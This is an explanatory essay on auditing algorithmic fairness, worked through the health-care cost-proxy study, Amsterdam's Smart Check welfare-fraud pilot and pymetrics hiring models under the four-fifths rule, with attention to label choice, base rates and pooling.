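At equal scores, Black and white patients' average costs differed by 3 to 4%. Obermeyer and colleagues remark that "by this metric, one could call the algorithm unbiased". But Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results also showed that they had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

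Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients' average cost was still higher ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more active conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2). Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the spending gap. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. A patient who never reaches a specialist costs little, and the algorithm treats low cost as a sign of low need. As long as the spending gap lasts, predicting cost more accurately will not remove the bias.

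### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's most quoted result is that the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly says that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced this increase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also attributes it to changing the label. The mistake is understandable, since the study's abstract says only that "remedying this disparity" would have this effect.

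The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it and swapped them if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real tool would have to predict. It also moved only Black patients above the threshold, so a very sick white patient below it stayed there. The figure therefore measures how large the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect a better label to produce that share.

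In a separate test of better labels, the researchers trained three models the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different label. They then looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
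| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These models differ modestly on the usual measures of performance, but the Black share of the group selected for help nearly doubles between the first row and the last. That gain is much smaller than the increase to 46.5%.

Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling the same number by predicted illness would have given 29.2%.

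The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because the test used past records, it doesn't show how many more patients got care, but it does show that the label caused most of the disparity.

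### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, analyse this case using *construct validity*, a concept from the social sciences. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or need for care, so researchers infer it from things they can record. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and distinguish seven aspects of it.

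Cost does well on face validity, the weakest of these. It looks like a plausible measure of need because sicker patients usually cost more. It does badly on content validity because need depends on a patient's health, while cost also depends on access to care. It also fails a test of predictive validity, which is whether a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Patients with equal predicted costs should have been about equally ill, but they were not.

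Another aspect, convergent validity, is agreement with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is weak evidence of validity if the measures share the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries evaluated all ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

The comparison of equally scored patients is much stronger evidence of bias than the racial makeup of the patients selected. Jacobs and Wallach find it suspicious that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, given the racial disparities in American health. But Black patients made up just 12% of the sample, so they were already over-represented among those selected.

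Using cost as the label made some sense because the programmes exist partly to save money. A score calibrated for cost might be fair enough for an insurer that cared only about savings. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and can raise spending on primary and home care. The score also fell short of the manufacturer's stated goal, which was to predict complex health needs.

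The programmes are meant for the patients who will benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But someone with six conditions that extra nursing cannot improve may benefit less than someone with three that it can. So even if the label were changed from cost to a perfect measure of illness, the score would still use illness as a proxy for benefit.

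### Why fairness tests on the recorded outcome miss the fault

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In each group, 20 patients will cost $12,000 next year and 80 will cost $6,000. A score predicts every bill exactly, and the hospital enrols everyone who will cost $12,000. This score passes all the tests from the COMPAS dispute at once. It is calibrated, its error rates are zero in both groups, and it selects 20% of each. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because prediction is perfect and the base rates are equal.

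The same bills could arise in two ways. In the first, the hospital spends $6,000 per chronic condition on everyone, so the enrolled patients have two conditions and the rest have one. In the second, it spends $6,000 per condition on Group 1 but only $3,000 on Group 2. The enrolled patients in Group 2 then have four conditions, and those it turns away have two, as many as the patients it enrols from Group 1. The second hospital is treating Group 2 badly, but a fairness test computed from scores, recorded costs and group membership must give the same result in both cases because its inputs are identical. Collecting data on more patients or choosing a different criterion would not help, because the test would still lack information about illness.

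Comparing selection rates requires no outcome data, but it would have been misleading in the real case too. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the score appeared to favour them. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RISED*, a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, that standard parity checks could not have flagged the problem.

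A biased outcome can also make the result of a fairness test improve while the real disparity grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments on models that outline objects in pictures. The experimenters deliberately corrupted the labels, then compared the models' accuracy across groups using both the corrupted labels and clean ones. On a set of face photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% increased the gap measured with clean labels from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points, but a developer who had only the corrupted labels would have seen the gap shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points.

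### Using formal methods to find a bad proxy

The health-care failure came from the choice of label, not from the mathematics. The test that revealed the bias has the same formula as the test the score passed, with illness in place of cost. The repair was also formal, as the researchers changed the label, retrained the model and measured the disparity again. But the formula doesn't specify which outcome to use as Y, so trying a different one took people who suspected that spending was a poor guide to need and had the health records to check.

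Bellibatlu and colleagues require that the second measure be clinically defensible, come from outside the training data and not be calculated from the training label. The count of chronic conditions largely meets this standard, because it comes from health records while the costs come from insurance claims. However, it still depends on access to doctors, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data miss illnesses in people who have trouble getting care. If Black patients had more undiagnosed conditions, the true difference in illness was larger than 26%. The laboratory results are useful because they do not depend on a recorded diagnosis, although someone still has to order the test.

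In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the illness data in a synthetic version of the hospital's dataset to locate the score's errors more precisely. They converted the score into a prediction of chronic conditions and detected no average error across all patients. When they grouped similar patients, they found that the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third and too much for the others. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest group, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Raising everyone's predictions in that group would address the underprediction but leave the racial gap. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit works only because a better outcome than cost was available.

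Often there is no direct measure of the intended target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that someone could measure but has not, such as detailed health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person has committed. An institution can pay to collect better data on the first kind, at least for a sample, but for the second it can only compare imperfect proxies.

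*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for this harder situation. The auditor names one or more acceptable proxies for the target and one outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting. For a university admissions model, these might be later grades and the applicant's race. The algorithm passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the forbidden outcome. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failure is inconclusive because a valid algorithm can fail the test. Passing is also limited evidence, because the result depends on which outcomes the auditor names. The health-care score probably predicted high spending much better than it predicted race, so it might well have passed with cost as the acceptable proxy. To catch the fault, an auditor would have had to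 suspect the label already and name illness as the acceptable proxy and cost as the forbidden outcome.

Developers have an incentive not to check whether a label matches the outcome they care about, because the easiest outcome to predict gives the best performance figures. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national model in Latin America that scores children for the risk that someone will violate their rights. Of the five possible labels the auditors examined, the developers had chosen entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. The model could predict that label best, but it was not the closest to a violation of rights. The auditors recommended telling every user about this mismatch. They delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

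## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and its equalised error burden

Amsterdam tried to avoid the kind of mistake US hospitals made with the health-care score when it built an algorithm to screen welfare applications. The city deliberately chose a definition of fairness, tested the model against it, and corrected the model when it fell short. In a 2023 trial on live applications, the corrected model's errors again fell unevenly, this time on different groups. The deployment assumption, that a property found in testing will hold in use, had failed.

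Outsiders rarely get to see such a failure in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems exist. In Amsterdam, privacy law barred officials from sharing applicants' records with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says reporters instead sent the city their own tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

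### How the city built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to a city official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

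The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people must repay excess benefits, and that the aim was to prevent such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

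Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that officials can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely stand-ins such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

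The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. Also, more than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population the model would screen.

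The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, did not. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research website, lists its three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as risk factors was discriminatory.
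- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. (In its letter the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.)
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and several other inputs, then continued. This at least partly answered the first objection, but changing the inputs could not answer the other two. Elected city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

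### Four measures of the first model's errors

The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same fraction of all the people in each group, a fraction called the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected equal false discovery rates because they thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also practical because the city can calculate it without investigating anyone the model did not flag.

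Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, so it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last.

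The table also reveals the base rates. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate p, so

p = 1 − (false positive share)/(false positive rate).

This gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. These are the shares labelled investigation-worthy, which does not mean they committed fraud. Both figures are very high for ordinary applicants, so they probably describe the city's records of past investigations.

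Because the base rates differ so much, equalising the false positive share still leaves a disparity in false positive rates. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group. About 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group were not investigation-worthy, so the false positive rates would be 34% and 26%. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in every form correctly would still be more likely to face a needless investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done the same.

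### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

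The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which institutions seldom do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example that uses a common method, each group has 1,000 past cases, and 55% of all cases are investigation-worthy. For each group and outcome, the weight is the number of cases there would be if both groups had that 55% rate, divided by the actual number.

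| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.92 | 550 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.13 | 450 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 500 | 1.10 | 550 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 500 | 0.90 | 450 |

Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights in the same pattern. In the example's weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so a model trained on that data gains little from inputs that mainly indicate nationality. This helps correct the labels if caseworkers had judged foreign applicants too harshly, but it removes a real difference from the training data if the groups did differ.

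Either way, the weights guarantee nothing about the errors a model will make on new applicants, so the city had to measure them. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth a closer look.

The city announced in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." His statement goes well beyond the test result, which covered one measure of error on one set of past applications.

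Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by migration background could leave the model unfair to, for example, women with a migration background. This challenges the coverage assumption, and Lighthouse Reports found a similar problem for full-time parents. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for them than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap.

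Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, objects more generally to fixes of this kind. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says there are "a billion ways" to satisfy a constraint such as equal selection, and that many may not serve its purpose. Amsterdam could have equalised the false positive share by wrongly flagging fewer non-Western applicants or more Western ones, and both would have scored equally well on its fairness measure.

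### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ. It says reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, the flagging rate or both.

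The impossibility theorems do not imply this. They rule out reducing every gap to zero, except in special cases, but it is often possible to reduce several large gaps together. For instance, suppose the city had found better information about Dutch applicants and left the model for non-Dutch applicants unchanged.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch, first model | Dutch, improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
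| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 36.0% |

All four gaps are smaller, even though the base rates are still 60% and 47%. The improved model also flags 54% of the Dutch applicants who warrant investigation, up from 44%.

The trade-off is real when a designer can only change how readily the model flags each group. Raising the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants would lower their false positive rate towards the Dutch level. But it would normally also make the flags on them more reliable, and these were already more reliable than the flags on Dutch applicants. Reweighting seems to have had much the same effect. Lighthouse Reports is therefore right about what happened in Amsterdam, but a better model might have avoided the trade-off.

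### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had gone the other way in the first test. The number of investigations rose when it should have fallen, and according to Lighthouse Reports, investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose the cases.

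The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that the number of false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But if investigators looked into more people and found problems at about the same rate, the number of false positives must have risen. Both accounts can be right only if the city meant that false positives fell slightly as a share of all flags.

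### Why the test result did not carry over

The simplest explanation for the reversal is chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of applicants overall. A 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, and a difference at least that large would arise more than a third of the time even if the model treated the sexes identically. If it wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the same relative gap would mean 176 women and 144 men, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The reporters also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

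Chance may therefore account for some of the reversal, but the pilot was also too small to rule out bias, so it does not support the city's claim of equal treatment.

Another possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the population on which developers test a model and the one on which they use it. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses a simple form of it, in which each group's base rate changes but the mix of characteristics among people with the outcome, and among people without it, stays the same within each group. The paper proves that a model's false positive and false negative rates then stay the same in each group, so error rates that were equal across groups remain equal. Flagging rates and predictive values can still become unequal between groups.

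The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose as its measure, can also drift when base rates change. Equal error rates would have stayed equal under this kind of shift.

But a change in base rates would probably have pushed the gap the other way. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group when the base rates were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Its false positive rates would be 37.5% and 28.3%. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. For Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged more often, about a quarter of non-Dutch applicants would have to merit investigation, even if no Dutch applicant did.

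A deeper shift is more plausible, because everyone in the training data had already aroused suspicion. Among such people, having several registered addresses might be a reliable sign of an incorrect application, while among ordinary applicants it might mean only that someone moves often.

Shifts of this kind are hard to repair. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that can decline to answer when they are unsure. When only the mix of outcomes changed, precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. An exact correction for the new mix restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the problem could not be detected from the inputs alone. After a 10% shift, the system declined every case even when recalibrated with fresh labels. When the shift was 2.5%, monitoring caught it within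 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and Amsterdam's whole pilot had fewer cases than that.

The subjective labels may also have distorted the comparison. A flag counts as wrong if an investigator later decides that the application did not need investigating. If investigators find fault more readily with foreign applicants, fewer of their flags will count as wrong, and the false positive share will look lower for the group treated more harshly. The same doubt applies to the city's finding that caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals.

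The threshold explains the increase in investigations better than it explains the reversal. In data where half the cases are investigation-worthy, a calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% probability that an applicant is investigation-worthy. If only 7% of applicants are investigation-worthy and nothing else differs, the same score means a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a probability of at least 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix but finds the reversal harder to explain. Random variation and the unusual training data seem the most likely causes of the reversal, but the pilot was too small to distinguish between them.

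### Two readings of the ending

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and in April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The safeguards arguably worked, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured whether it was fair and effective, and stopped when it could not show that it was either. De Koning had wanted another year or so to refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. However, the city learned this through a pilot that put some people through needless investigations, and the Participation Council had advised against the experiment more than a year before it began.

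On the other reading, the city rejected a biased model and returned to caseworkers who were also biased. The city's own analysis found that the caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, who also fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to the old process was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening in the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with, so the pilot offers little help in deciding which process was fairer.

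The two readings are compatible. The city had promised to show that the model did not discriminate, so it had good reason to stop when it couldn't, even though it had never asked its caseworkers to meet the same standard.

Evidence that the caseworkers were biased did not persuade the project's critics to accept the model. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its distrust of people on benefits. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but someone it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

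In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether because every human being has it. He announced a new pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, hoping to find out whether bias played a part. Random checks would supply outcomes for people whom nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. The city could use these outcomes to estimate the base rate in each group and to see whom its caseworkers overlook. But it would have to investigate some people without grounds for suspicion, and it had built Smart Check partly to spare people needless investigations.

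## Hiring models built to pass the four-fifths rule

Amsterdam had to choose its own measure of fairness, but companies that sell hiring software in the United States often use the four-fifths rule from a 1978 regulation, which compares how often an employer selects people from different groups. One vendor, pymetrics, built its models to pass this test, and outside auditors reported in 2021 that its process worked as described. Researchers who later studied 4.2 million applications found that the models' recommendations passed across all jobs combined but often failed for individual jobs. The coverage assumption failed because the test was met for the vendor's business as a whole, while people apply for particular jobs.

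### The impact ratio and its legal status

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom an employer hires or moves on to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.**

If an employer interviews 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio suits hiring because it doesn't require data on job performance, which an employer never gets for the applicants it rejects.

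Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment is deliberate, as when a recruiter discards a résumé because the applicant's name sounds Black. Disparate impact occurs when a procedure that looks neutral has substantially different results for different groups. The four-fifths rule is a test for disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted it in August 1978, in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

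Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, the regulators' term for such a disparity. The word "generally" leaves the agencies room to act on a smaller gap or overlook a larger one. EEOC guidance also asks whether the gap is statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, the test statistic is

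z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the groups' chances were really equal, a gap large enough to make z at least 1.96 in either direction would arise about 5% of the time.

An employer that fails the test may still be acting lawfully, because another part of the Code, *Discrimination defined* (2016), treats a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory *unless justified*. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Passing the test proves little about fairness, since an employer that interviewed the best half of its male applicants and a random half of its female applicants would have an impact ratio of 1.0.

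Vendors have nevertheless treated the rule almost as a definition of fairness. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics wrote that experts in human-resources compliance consider a hiring procedure fair only if it is free of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. That makes the absence of disparate impact necessary for fairness, but it can easily lead to calling a model fair because it passes the four-fifths rule.

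The four-fifths rule may not last, because the EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review notes that the agency's 2026 agenda states its intent but does not change the law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants to a pymetrics client play a dozen or more short online games. The games are adapted from psychological studies and are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) described how the company turned the results into a screening model.

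First, 50 to 100 of the client's best performers in the role played the games. The company then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of people in its database, chosen to resemble likely applicants. The model used no demographic data. Next, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each protected group. The company searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and kept the impact ratio above 0.8. If it found none, it either worked with the client to redefine who counted as a high performer or abandoned the model.

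The four-fifths rule therefore limited which models pymetrics could select, but the training algorithm received no information about race or sex. The resulting guarantee was that every standard model would have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in the bias group, for both sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores.

### What the 2021 audit checked

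Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited this guarantee in the summer of 2020. They examined the source code, records of seven completed projects, and the full data from one of them. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and used demographic data only for testing. The auditors also played the part of a dishonest client and submitted manipulated data about existing employees, but they never got a biased model past the test.

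The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Missing data could also have distorted the impact ratios. Some groups had more missing values than others, and pymetrics replaced them with the median for all players, even though the groups often played differently. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and retested the model, and it still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. That range doesn't cover an employer that wants only the top tenth of applicants.

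Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the audit's limits. The two sides had agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure ability or predict performance at work, or how pymetrics retested its models on real applicants after deployment.

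The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university and employed four of the paper's eight authors. The contract reduced the conflict of interest by requiring payment before the auditors delivered their findings and giving them the final say over what they published. The audit's narrow scope probably matters more to readers than the conflict of interest.

Most important, the auditors could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. The group came from a database of players in 191 countries, about 40% in the United States, who had applied for many kinds of work. Applicants for one engineering job in one city may play the games quite differently from that group. The company told the auditors that it retested deployed models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. That would be the right safeguard if it worked.

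### Passing overall and failing by job

An impact ratio also depends on which applications go into it. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Job B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.0 |

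Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and with a z of about 6.5, chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet the groups' selection rates are exactly equal when the jobs are combined. Someone from Group 2 who wants job A gains nothing from the group's advantage in job B.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of each group's applicants for job A and 20% for job B. If 800 of Group 1's 1,000 applicants apply for job A and 800 of Group 2's 1,000 apply for job B, with the rest applying for the other job, the combined selection rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47.

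In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested both levels with data from pymetrics, which could not veto their findings. They analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treated the rest as rejected because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to review them all by hand.

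| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions analysed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had reported similar pooled results. But 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful racial group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

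Pooling hid the problem mainly by mixing positions that had large disparities with many that had small ones. The disparities did not cancel out as they do in the two-job example, because very few positions disadvantaged white applicants. Pooling only similar jobs still hid the problem. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions analysed had adverse impact.

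Results looked worse in one respect for combinations of race and sex, which the 2021 audit left out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. But this test is harder to pass because it compares each group with the most successful of eight groups instead of four.

### How much the position-level results show

The figures in the table are already corrected for the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard method that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without this correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have been flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants.

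The correction does not show that all 82 models had a true ratio below 0.8, because the significance test only tests whether two selection rates differ, not whether they differ by a fifth. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 60% and 51%, a ratio of 0.85, and 200 people from each group apply. The observed ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the gap will be significant before any correction. Some of the 82 models may therefore have met the standard in the long run, with disparities that were real but smaller than they appeared.

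The results are also consistent with the audit. The auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested each standard model on its bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants. A model can pass on the bias group and fail on the applicants if the two groups differ. This kind of distribution shift may have affected Amsterdam's model. The company's checks after deployment either missed many of these disparities or came too late to prevent them.

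About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect this led them to undercount adverse impact, partly because they could not analyse positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The measured selection rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

The study applied an American legal standard to applicants from around the world, most commonly from London. Even for American jobs, adverse impact does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether the models picked good workers, whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, or how employers used the recommendations. They also had data from only one vendor, whose games differ greatly from the résumé screening that many other vendors offer.

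### Systemic rejection

Testing each position separately would still miss a harm to individuals. If many employers buy from the same vendor, a person rejected by one model may be rejected by the others too. Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic rejection* for being turned down for every position one applies for, and *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms.

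Suppose 1,000 people apply to four employers, each of which rejects half of the men and half of the women. If the employers decide independently, all four will reject about 63 of the same people, but if they use the same model, all four will reject the same 500. Each employer has an impact ratio of 1.0 in both cases and can't tell from its own records which case it is in. Pooling the employers' selection rates would not help, because the people rejected everywhere need not share a race or sex. Detecting the difference requires tracking individual applicants across employers.

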